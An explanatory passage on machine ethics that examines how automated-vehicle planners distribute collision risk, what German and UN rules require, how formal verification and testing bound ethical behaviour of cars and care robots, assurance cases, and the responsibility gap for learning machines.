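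2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk" drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that still contains any.
4. It starts to drive the cheapest one, then plans again at the next time step.

A neural network predicts where each road user will probably go and how uncertain that prediction is. The planner uses this to calculate the probability *p* that the car and that road user will be in the same place at the same time. It then assigns each trajectory the highest value of *p* × *H* along it.

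Harm depends mainly on how suddenly a collision changes a person's speed:

Δ*v*ₐ = *m*ᵦ / (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ) × √(*v*ₐ² + *v*ᵦ² − 2*v*ₐ*v*ᵦ cos *α*)

Here *m* and *v* are the masses and speeds of the two road users, and *α* is the angle between them. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, her speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. Geisslinger and colleagues use American crash data to convert this change in speed into a probability of serious injury, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. They deliberately leave out age, gender and property damage.

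If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind them as long as that option is valid. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares only the risks.

Four other principles enter the cost of risk:

| Principle | What it measures | Formula, for *n* road users |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | Average risk | *J*_B = Σ*R*ᵢ / *n* |
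| Equality | Average difference in risk between two people | *J*_E = Σ\|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ\| / number of pairs |
| Maximin | The worst possible harm, however unlikely | *J*_M = (largest *H*ᵢ)^γ |
| Responsibility | Risk to people who helped to create the danger | *J*_R = Σ*r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ |

The total is a weighted sum:

*J* = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R

The last term is negative, so the planner gives less weight to the risk to someone who bears responsibility for it. The share of responsibility, *r*, runs from 0 to just under 1. It rises if the person breaks a traffic rule, and drivers of motor vehicles always have a small share because their vehicles are heavy and fast.

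### Three people and two manoeuvres

An invented example shows how the principles can disagree. A car has a choice between manoeuvres A and B, which give three people these risks:

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Other driver | Total | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Manoeuvre B | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Minimising total risk favours B, while equalising risks favours A, as does protecting the person worst off, because B doubles the cyclist's risk.

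In the planner's formulas, the average risk is 0.02 for A and about 0.0167 for B. The average difference in risk between two people is 0 for A and about 0.0233 for B. With equal weights, these terms add up to 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B, so the planner chooses A. It would choose B only if the weight on average risk were more than seven times the weight on equality.

The maximin term does not help protect the cyclist here because it depends on the worst possible harm, not on risk. Suppose a collision would do her a harm of 0.8 in both manoeuvres, with a probability of 2.5% in A and 5% in B. Her risk is twice as high in B, but the worst possible harm is 0.8 in both, so the term is the same. A designer who wants to protect the person at greatest risk would need a different term.

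The equality term can also favour a manoeuvre that makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose manoeuvre C gave all three people a risk of 0.04. Compared with B, the cyclist's risk would be no lower and the other two would face eight times the risk. With equal weights, C also scores 0.04, so the planner would rank B and C equally. With slightly more weight on equality, it would rank C above B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is a good reason to keep the weight on equality low or to rule out such manoeuvres.

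### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing such software. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. They covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The "ethical" planner weighted its principles equally, the "selfish" one minimised only the car's own risk, and the "standard" one ignored risk.

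Most risks were close to zero with all three, so the comparison uses the 100 highest values for each group:

| Group | Ethical planner compared with the selfish one |
|---|---|
| The car itself | Similar risk |
| All other road users | Clearly lower risk |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Clearly lower risk, though still high because a collision hurts them more |

Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner moved some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and they gained more than the car lost. This is the most encouraging result because it suggests that a car may be able to protect people outside it with little added risk to its passengers.

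The harm done in simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, but part of the advantage disappeared for people outside the car, to whom the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. Either could be the cause, but if a planner's risk estimates don't match the harm that follows, it may distribute the estimated risk fairly but not the actual harm.

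Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), the software had run only in simulation as of February 2023, and the next step was to try it on a research vehicle called EDGAR.

Other researchers have reused the design. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a planner with the Bayes, equality and maximin terms and compares it with a selfish mode. It leaves out responsibility and treats all road users equally.

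### Objections to the planner

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the criticism as two charges, that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

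The first charge seems fair for maximin. Geisslinger and colleagues trace maximin to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, where it protects the people with the worst prospects over a whole life. A rule about the worst injury in a single manoeuvre is different and needs its own defence.

The second charge is also true, as the choice between A and B shows, but it is less damaging, because principles that never conflicted would hardly need weights. The bigger problem is that the weights then determine the ethical answer, and Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose any. They want a social consensus to set both the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and planned user studies as a first step. Until there is such a consensus, anyone can set the weight on equality close to zero and still call the planner ethical.

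The responsibility principle is the most troubling. The planner treats a pedestrian as responsible if a collision would happen somewhere she could not legally have been. It would therefore give less weight to the safety of a child who runs into the road after a ball than to that of an adult on the pavement. The planner never uses age, but children break traffic rules more readily than adults. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the principle will discourage people from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop. They concede that someone may run into the street to escape an attacker, and that a car can't determine this. An ordinary driver would brake just as hard for the child as for the adult, and it is hard to see why an automated car should not do the same.

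The formulas also appear to contain a slip. In the preprint, the Bayes term divides by the number of road users, *n*, but the responsibility term does not. With three road users and *r* = 0.5, the two terms together multiply the pedestrian's risk by 1/3 − 1/2, which is negative, so endangering her would lower the value of the car's cost function. Geisslinger and colleagues clearly did not intend this, since they chose the shared weight to prevent it. Dividing both terms by *n* would solve the problem.

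### Risk from another person's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the planner for estimating everybody's risk from the car's own perspective. For example, a driverless car might overtake a slower car through its blind spot and pull in front of it. The driverless car's sensors have tracked the slower car throughout, so the planner rates the manoeuvre as safe. But the other driver has only just noticed the driverless car and may reasonably feel endangered.

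According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, risk can differ between two road users because a collision would hurt one more, or because one knows less about what the other will do. They write that the earlier planner accounts for neither difference. Their criticism about harm is too harsh, because the planner's harm formula gives the cyclist a far larger change in speed than the car. They are right about knowledge, because the planner models the car's uncertainty about other people but not their uncertainty about the car.

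Their own planner can minimise one of three quantities: the risk as the car estimates it for itself (egoistic), the risk as it would appear to other road users (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). To estimate how the risk appears to other road users, the car assumes that they expect roughly the path it has planned, with low, moderate or high uncertainty.

They tested these versions in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where vehicles merge and 65 recorded on an American motorway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic version and three times with each of the other two, for 4,781 runs in total.

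The collective version increased the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7% compared with the egoistic version, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%. In one scenario at the T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other road users could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

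Pure altruism did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting other road users better than the collective version did. Consideration for others slowed the car only slightly. At the T-junction, the collective car travelled about 52 metres on average in the simulated period, about 1% less than the egoistic one. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers also accept some risk to benefit others.

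An 8% increase in a large risk can outweigh a 20% decrease in a small one, although in this study the collective version's combined risk was never higher than the egoistic version's. More importantly, the percentages describe estimated risk, not crashes. The other vehicles never reacted to the car, so the simulation couldn't show whether a surprised driver would brake or swerve. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the others' uncertainty by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scenario, because models that predict it are still at an early stage.

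The collective version also has no term for fairness. It adds up the risks to the car and to other road users, so with the figures in the invented example it would choose B and double the cyclist's risk. Considering everyone's position and dividing risk fairly are separate requirements. A planner could combine this way of estimating risk with a limit on the highest individual risk.

### What public bodies require

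In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving published rules that put human life above animals and property, and prohibit any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Under these rules, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

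The commission couldn't agree on the reasoning behind this. In one passage, it argues that before anyone knows who the victims will be, everybody has an interest in software that minimises their number, provided it reduces each road user's risk equally. In another, it refuses to offset one life against several, even in an emergency.

The proviso about equal reductions matters because the argument from shared interest works for people who switch between positions, but not for those who only cycle. Someone who spends a third of her time in each of the three positions in the example has an average risk of about 0.0167 if cars choose B and 0.02 if they choose A, so she should prefer B. Someone who only cycles has a risk of 0.04 under B and 0.02 under A.

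Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of this into law. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm
- gives human life the highest priority when harm to different legal interests is unavoidable
- does not weight human lives by personal characteristics when harm to one person or another is unavoidable.

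The Act neither forbids offsetting lives against one another nor requires the car to save the larger number. It therefore leaves the choice between A and B open, since both treat the three people as equals in some sense.

A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. A 2022 decree added the rule that if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not treat those people's protection as less important than its occupants'. A planner that explicitly puts its occupants first would break this rule. It is less clear whether choosing B would, because B protects the passenger at the cyclist's expense, but a planner may choose it only for its lower total.

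A European Commission expert group published 20 non-binding recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as extreme cases of ordinary risk management and recommends shared ethical principles for dividing risk. It also wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. The Munich planner makes protection more equal, but not to that level, and no route planner can give cyclists the physical protection of a car body.

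UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a human must be ready to take over. Hölzer summarises three conditions that a car must meet before it swerves to avoid a collision:

1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
2. It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
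3. It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably.

Suppose one manoeuvre in the example is braking and the other is swerving. If A is braking, swerving (B) makes the cyclist less safe. If B is braking, swerving (A) makes the passenger and the other driver less safe. The first condition, applied to each person separately, therefore rules out swerving in both cases.

This fits Hölzer's own conclusion that braking should be the default in an emergency. He argues that a swerve creates new uncertainty, because other people may react unpredictably and the sensors may have missed someone. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student and gives the views as his own. The argument is convincing for a car that can't predict the results of a swerve well. But braking also divides risk, and a motorcyclist close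 behind may bear most of it. A default for emergencies also doesn't help a car decide how much room to leave a cyclist in ordinary driving.

### What operators have disclosed

Outsiders have little information to check whether commercial cars follow these principles. Holstein and colleagues note that the source code is typically proprietary, and that legislators have chosen to examine how the vehicles behave instead of controlling the software. The Mercedes statement is the closest thing to a disclosure, but it described an intention for future cars.

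Geisslinger, Tolksdorf, Hölzer and their co-authors cite no company with driverless cars in service that has published how it weighs one road user's risk against another's. They were not surveying operators, so this is only weak evidence that no such company has. Both research teams also compared their planners with selfish versions they had written themselves, so their results don't show how selfish commercial cars are.

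An operator could keep its code private and still publish useful figures, such as how much room its cars leave when overtaking cyclists and how much less they leave when a van is coming the other way. Outsiders can learn a good deal about the weights from such figures. For example, if a fleet used the Munich formula and regularly chose B over A, an outsider could work out that it gave average risk more than seven times the weight of equality.

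## Verifying ethical behaviour and arguing that the evidence is enough

Suppose the care robot announces its owner's incontinence tablets in front of a guest. There may be no rule about guests, or the program may fail to follow the rule in some cases. It is also possible that the rule and the program are both sound, but the vision system misclassified the guest as a coat on a chair.

Developers need different evidence to rule out each cause:

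| Question | Main evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules right? | Reviews by users and experts, comparison with people's judgements | The reviewers overlook a case or share a bias |
| Does the decision-maker follow the rules? | Formal verification | The decision-maker acts on a false belief |
| Does the whole machine follow the rules in the world? | Simulation, physical trials, records from use | The trials include too few rare situations |

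A rule set can be free of conflicts and still be wrong, so consistency checks answer only part of the question about rules.

### Checking every state of a model

Formal verification uses logic or exhaustive search to show that a system has a stated property. Model checking, which engineers also use to compare SLEEC rules, tests the property in every state a model can reach.

Take an early design of the care robot in which software controls the light that tells its owner the camera is on. Her son and daughter can both watch through the camera. The light comes on when someone starts watching and goes off when someone stops. The designers want this property:

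□((son watching ∨ daughter watching) → light on)

The symbol □ means "always", ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if … then". Three yes-or-no facts give eight conceivable states. The checker starts with nobody watching and the light off, and follows every possible event. It reaches six states, two of which break the property. It also lists the events that lead to the fault: the son starts watching, the daughter starts, and the son stops, which turns the light off while the daughter is still watching. A tester who tried one viewer at a time would miss this fault. If the light goes off only when the last viewer stops, the robot can reach just four states, and the property holds in all of them.

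Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of conceivable states, so 30 facts give more than a billion. Engineers therefore simplify the model, and the verification result covers only what they kept in it. For example, this model leaves out the bulb, so checking it can't detect that the bulb has failed.

### What the proofs about ethical choice cover

For a 2015 study, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the consequence engine in Java so that a model checker could explore the program itself. The checker needed a finite number of states, so they used a small grid. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of the two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

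The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that the humans never fell into the hole, because the robot sometimes had no safe path to them. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a weaker property for each human:

□((*B* danger ∧ *B* path) → □¬*B* fallen)

Here *B* means "the robot believes", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If the robot ever believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never afterwards believe that she has fallen into the hole.

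As bracketed in the paper, the formula's first □ covers only the part before the arrow. Read literally, the formula therefore imposes a requirement only if the human is in danger and reachable at every moment, and is trivially true otherwise. The explanation in words makes the stronger meaning clear, but a checker tests only the formula it is given.

A second tool, PRISM, calculated probabilities from the same model. One human never fell into the hole, and the other fell with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32). This is compatible with the proof because the property applies only when the robot has a safe path, so proving it does not guarantee that both humans stay safe.

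Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, and the human or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four together. The checker confirmed two properties among others:

- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave the human in the hole, every other action would do so too.
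- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, every other action would also do so, or would harm the human through a fall or a collision.

The proof confirms that the engine follows the priorities Dennis and colleagues intended, but not that those priorities are sensible. For example, the property about the robot means that the engine would drive the robot into the hole to spare a human a light bump. Dennis and colleagues concede that their language can't express an exception for cases where the robot has much more to lose than the human.

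The check also missed a problem that arises when an action harms several people. The engine adds up the harm to everyone of the same type. In the original example of the robot and the hole, a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, so three collisions would score 12 and the engine would let one person fall instead. The checker could not find this problem because no abstract action included more than one human collision.

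Dennis and colleagues do not report how many states were explored or how long it took, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work on a larger system.

Dennis and colleagues had earlier proved that the aircraft agent, which ranks plans by the principles they might break, never carries out a plan that it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. If every plan breaks some principle, it picks the least unethical. The agent may still carry out an unethical plan when an ethical one is available if the route planner labels the plans wrongly.

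### The person the robot does not detect

If the robot misclassifies a woman in its camera image as a shadow, it doesn't form the belief that she is in danger. The condition before the arrow is then false, so the proved property still holds while she falls into the hole, just as it would if the camera were unplugged.

The proof is still useful after an accident, because it rules out the choice of action as the cause, so engineers know to look at perception instead. But a manufacturer that advertised an "ethically verified" robot based on such a proof would mislead its customers.

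Engineers can connect the proof to the world by writing down what each component assumes and guarantees. Farrell and colleagues recommend this style as a basic template for specifications. For example, the perception software might guarantee to detect a standing adult within five metres, in daylight, at least 999 times in 1,000. The decision-maker assumes this and guarantees a suitable response, but neither guarantee covers a woman lying on the floor at night.

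A single accuracy figure is also a poor guarantee, because some mistakes matter more than others. Farrell and colleagues point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. Recognising an object correctly may not be enough either, since a car might detect a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and infer that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

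Assumptions about other people are harder still. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the UK Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car follows this advice depends partly on the other driver. Suppose the car needs the road behind it clear for four seconds. A driver approaching at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in that time, and one at 70 km/h covers about 78. A proof that 65 metres is enough therefore relies on the assumption that other drivers keep to the speed limit, which some don't.

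### A logic of obligation for vehicles

The formulas so far describe what a machine does or believes. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, and it describes what an agent ought to do. The philosopher John Horty developed a version that derives obligations from the values of outcomes, and Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas apply this kind of logic to automated vehicles. A typical formula looks like this:

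⊙[car *cstit*: the car brakes]

The circle means "ought", and *cstit* stands for "sees to it that". In words, the car ought to see to it that it brakes.

To decide whether the formula is true, one compares the available actions in every situation that the car doesn't control. An action dominates another if its result is at least as good in every situation and better in at least one. The car ought to brake if every action that no other action dominates includes braking.

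In an invented example, a parked van hides part of a crossing, and higher values are better:

| Action | A child is behind the van | Nobody is behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the same speed | 0 | 10 |

Braking dominates, so the car ought to brake. But if the delay from braking lowers its score by one point, to 9 in both situations, keeping the same speed is better by one point when nobody is there. Neither action then dominates, so the car is no longer obliged to brake, even though keeping the same speed risks a child's life to save a few seconds.

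The comparison ignores the size of the difference and the chance that a child is there. A designer can restore the obligation to brake by giving the delay no value, but that is an ethical decision hidden in a table of scores. The logic is still useful because a program can work out which obligations follow from a set of values, so designers can discover the missing obligation before it leads to a crash.

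### Comparing the rules with people's judgements

No proof about a program can show that its rules are the right ones. One way to look for mistakes in the rules is to compare them with a separate account of what experts expect. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, July 2025) does this for a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot can accept her decision, try again later or try again at once.

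The robot receives ratings from 0 to 10 for the severity of her illness and for her mental condition. Fuzzy logic turns each rating into degrees of three categories, and rules then give the risk of physical harm:

| Severity of illness | Good mental condition | Average mental condition | Bad mental condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
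| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

Dyoub and Lisi translated the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from one condition to the next as rules apply. They checked it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules, and found none. They then compared the model with a reference model they had discussed with domain experts. The reference model included the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, which the first model left out. Nothing in the original rules indicated that this factor was missing, so no check of their structure could have found it.

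The revised model reproduced only one of the two expert judgements it was tested on. The experts expected support of more than 0.7 for trying again later, but Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.64 and concluded that the model still contains errors. However, their method multiplies the support by each rule's certainty, and the two rules involved each have a certainty of 0.8. Even if the robot were completely sure of its inputs, the support could not exceed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both certainties come from the reference model, so the experts' own numbers conflict, and a mismatch between a machine and its reference doesn't show which of them is wrong.

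The model also accounts for her right to refuse only through the choice of rules. A seriously ill woman of sound mind counts as a medium risk, so the robot asks her again later however firmly she has said no. The example is small, and Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that calculates risk.

They also describe an "ethical Turing test", which Anderson and colleagues advocate. An ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. An advantage is that nobody has to agree on a moral theory first. But ethicists disagree, so the result depends on who sets the standard. The machine may also give a matching answer for a bad reason. A written dilemma already contains the relevant facts, so the test doesn't show whether a robot would notice them in a kitchen.

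A perfect score on a short test may be weak evidence of ethical behaviour. A machine that matches an ethicist in all 20 dilemmas in a test could still disagree in about 14% of similar cases.

### How much testing can show

That 14% comes from a general rule about tests without failures. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

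(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is slightly too high for small numbers of trials.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 dilemmas | About 14% |
| 750 random combinations of conditions (the SLEEC enforcer's main test) | 0.4% |
| 3,000 tablet reminders | 0.1% |
| 300 million miles | 1 in 100 million miles |

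Testing is therefore a good way to find frequent failures. A few care robots could deliver 3,000 reminders within months. Rare failures take much more testing. To show that a fleet causes a certain kind of death less than once in 100 million miles, its operator needs about 300 million miles without one. A thousand cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take three years. If one such death occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 474 million miles, even if the fleet was as safe as its operator claimed.

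It is harder to test how a car handles moral conflicts than how often it crashes, because the car first has to encounter a conflict. Suppose it has to choose between endangering a cyclist and endangering an oncoming driver once in every 10 million miles. In 300 million miles it would face this choice about 30 times. If it chose acceptably every time, the upper bound on its rate of bad choices would still be about 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% would require 300 conflicts, which would take 3 billion miles.

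A simulator can produce 300 conflicts without any road driving, but they give a bound of 1% only if they resemble the conflicts on real roads and differ enough from one another to count as independent. Three hundred versions of the same junction are too similar to meet the second condition.

Someone also has to notice the failures. A car's sensors will usually record a crash, but a robot may mislead its owner without anyone realising. If observers miss half of all deceptions, the upper bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

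Software updates weaken the evidence further. If the thousand cars receive new software every month, they drive only about 8.3 million miles on each version. Those miles alone support a bound no better than 1 in 2.8 million miles. Engineers can reuse older results if they can show that the update didn't affect the behaviour in question. This is much easier for a change to one readable rule than for a retrained neural network. They can also rerun a proof after each update, which is a strong reason to keep the decision-maker small and separate.

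### Putting the evidence into an argument

Developers who have a proof, an expert review and two years of trials still need to explain why these are enough. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Its conclusion is always provisional, because new evidence can overturn it. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes how Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988.

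Menon and Alexander (2017), in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the claims for an ethics case that would accompany the safety case. The main claim is that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its context of use. Three claims support it:

| Claim | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|
| The engineers followed a suitable professional code | Training records, audits, documented processes |
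| The ethics built into the vehicle are well specified and fit local law and social norms | Legal documents, standards, records of public consultations |
| The design makes the vehicle follow those ethics closely enough | The design specification, the chosen risk profile, an analysis of remaining gaps |

The evidence suggested for the last claim is mostly about design decisions. A case for a car already in service should also include test results and records from the road.

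To justify a trade-off, developers name a risk profile, such as "fairness in improvement", and show that it reflects the ethics they specified. They then trace individual design decisions back to it. For example, if an autonomous car is meant to imitate a human driver, Menon and Alexander would expect "fairness in improvement", because that profile roughly preserves the existing pattern of risks.

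They also warn that imitating people may not satisfy the public. A driver has only a fraction of a second to react in an emergency, so people partly forgive a bad choice. An engineer has months to think about the same choice, so people may reasonably expect a better one.

Menon and Alexander accept that nobody can guarantee a perfectly ethical machine, just as nobody can guarantee a perfectly safe one. Developers therefore have to list the gaps between the specified ethics and the actual design and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. For example, if the specification requires 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist but the car leaves only 1.2 metres on narrow roads, the ethics case should record the gap, the reason for it and the remedy, such as staying behind the cyclist until the road widens.

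### Arguing from ethical principles

Porter and colleagues want an argument about the use of a system as a whole. They consider that use ethically acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The argument has four main principles, and transparency supports them all by making the evidence available in a form people can understand. They illustrate the argument with an imagined robotaxi service.

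| Principle | Claim | Possible evidence for a robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The service benefits the people it is supposed to benefit | Data on users' mobility and local air quality |
| Non-maleficence | It causes no unjustified harm | Monitoring of injuries and invasions of privacy |
| Respect for autonomy | It does not unduly restrict people's control over their lives | Consultation on what passengers and residents want the cars to consider |
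| Justice | It distributes benefits, risks and restrictions fairly | Tables of all three for each affected group |

Consultation can reveal wishes that a route planner would ignore. For example, a woman travelling alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party on the way.

The argument about justice deals with trade-offs in three steps:

1. The developers look for unacceptable combinations of roles. No group should bear risk without any benefit, and a group that gains very little should receive compensation.
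2. They check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being inaccessible to disabled people.
3. Specialists and affected groups, or their representatives, compare their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts. They adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise.

In the robotaxi example, agreement might depend on retraining for taxi drivers and on a promise to reconsider the service if air quality falls below a set level.

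This is a demanding standard. In the earlier example of a driverless fleet, people who only cycle might bear more risk and gain nothing. Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that nobody should deploy the system unless the developers can remove such a combination. Blocking a fleet that would save 30 lives a year is hard to accept, but the rule rightly presses the operator to pay for a remedy, such as separate cycle lanes.

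Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure non-financial benefits, psychological harm or limits on autonomy. They also leave open how far the argument should extend, for example whether it should include the miners who supply raw materials or people who will live with the environmental effects decades from now. They had not yet applied the pattern to a real system.

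### Arguments that look only for support

A serious objection to assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. The company has already spent its money, and its staff start from the claim that the system is acceptable, so they will naturally look for evidence that supports it. Suppose nine out of ten people in a trial could tell from the care robot's light whether its camera was on. The team may record "90% understood the light" and stop there. Someone trying to disprove the claim would ask why the tenth person could not, and might learn that she has poor eyesight, like many of the robot's future owners.

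Defenders of assurance cases can reply that people also look for confirmation when they don't use one, and that outsiders can at least see what to challenge in a written argument. Porter and colleagues intend their pattern for challenging confidence as well as justifying it, and they warn against using it as a checklist. They also want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful groups from dominating the discussion of trade-offs.

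The reply is convincing only if someone tries to refute the argument. The developers could state in advance which results would make them withdraw a claim, and publish failed tests along with successful ones. A reviewer assigned to refute the argument needs access to the machine and its data, enough time, and a fee that doesn't depend on approval. Without such a reviewer, a neat diagram of claims may make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

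### Verification problems in the 2026 roadmap

In their June 2026 roadmap, Farrell and colleagues treat combining evidence as an open problem. They ask whether different techniques deserve different levels of confidence, whether anyone can calculate an overall figure, and whether two techniques applied to the same system verify the same property. It is easy to mistake two different properties for the same one. For example, a proof might establish that the care robot stays silent whenever it believes a guest is present, while a trial measures whether it stays silent when a guest is actually there.

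In one of their case studies, a robot called BERT 2 helped a person assemble a table and had to hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip were right. Researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of one method to improve the models or requirements of the others. The task was narrow, and Farrell and colleagues list scaling up the approach as an open problem.

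Simulations can also make a design look better than it is. In a project on a robot arm that grasps space debris, some requirements seemed satisfactory in simulation but not when researchers tested them on physical hardware. Learned perception is also hard to verify, because training data may contain too few people with umbrellas, and new kinds of street furniture appear after a car has gone into service. Laws and public attitudes change too, so even a correct proof may show compliance with an outdated rule.

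For these reasons, Farrell and colleagues want verification to continue throughout a system's life. They ask how many tests are enough but don't give a number. The 3/*n* rule gives a number only while the system and its surroundings stay the same.

They expect shared benchmarks and templates for evidence within 10 years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in 10 to 20 years, and systems that monitor and verify themselves after more than 20. The date for assurance patterns looks late, since Porter and colleagues had already proposed one in 2022, although it still needs trials on real systems. The distant date for self-verification may be justified, because a robot that checks its own conduct with the same camera that missed the guest will not detect the mistake.

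## Who answers when a system causes harm

Even a carefully verified machine will sometimes harm someone. Suppose the programmer who forgot summer time is never found out, and the woman with the care robot takes her heart tablet an hour late and faints. Three kinds of responsibility are then at issue:

- **Causal responsibility**: whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm? The programmer's did, and so did the robot's late reminder.
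- **Moral responsibility**: who deserves blame? It may be the programmer, or a manager who cut the time for testing.
- **Legal responsibility**: who has to pay compensation or face a penalty? The manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody there deserves blame.

As Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) write in *Mind the Gaps*, a person can be morally responsible without being legally responsible, and vice versa. A law can therefore guarantee the woman compensation without settling who is to blame.

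### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly take the blame. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't.
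3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so the manufacturer can no longer predict or check what it will do in a particular case.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

No one is therefore responsible for some harmful actions. For example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower could leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. A robot pet could learn to gallop because this saves its battery, and then run into a small child.

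The first step seems too demanding. The lift's manufacturer could not predict that this man would wait on that day, but it knew that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people. It could have added a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. A drunk driver can't predict whom she will hit either, and people still blame her for taking the risk.

Matthias argues that this kind of knowledge doesn't settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts perform almost optimally, he writes, this doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly disclosing the dangers, but treats this as a separate point. It looks more like the main point, because much of the responsibility gap closes if one asks who decided to release the machine, and with what precautions, instead of who controlled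 its last movement.

In some cases nobody is to blame, such as when a system causes a kind of harm that no careful developer could have foreseen. Society already accepts such cases for simpler machines. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and everyone shares the cost. Learning machines could make such cases more common, which is a good reason to arrange compensation that doesn't depend on blame.

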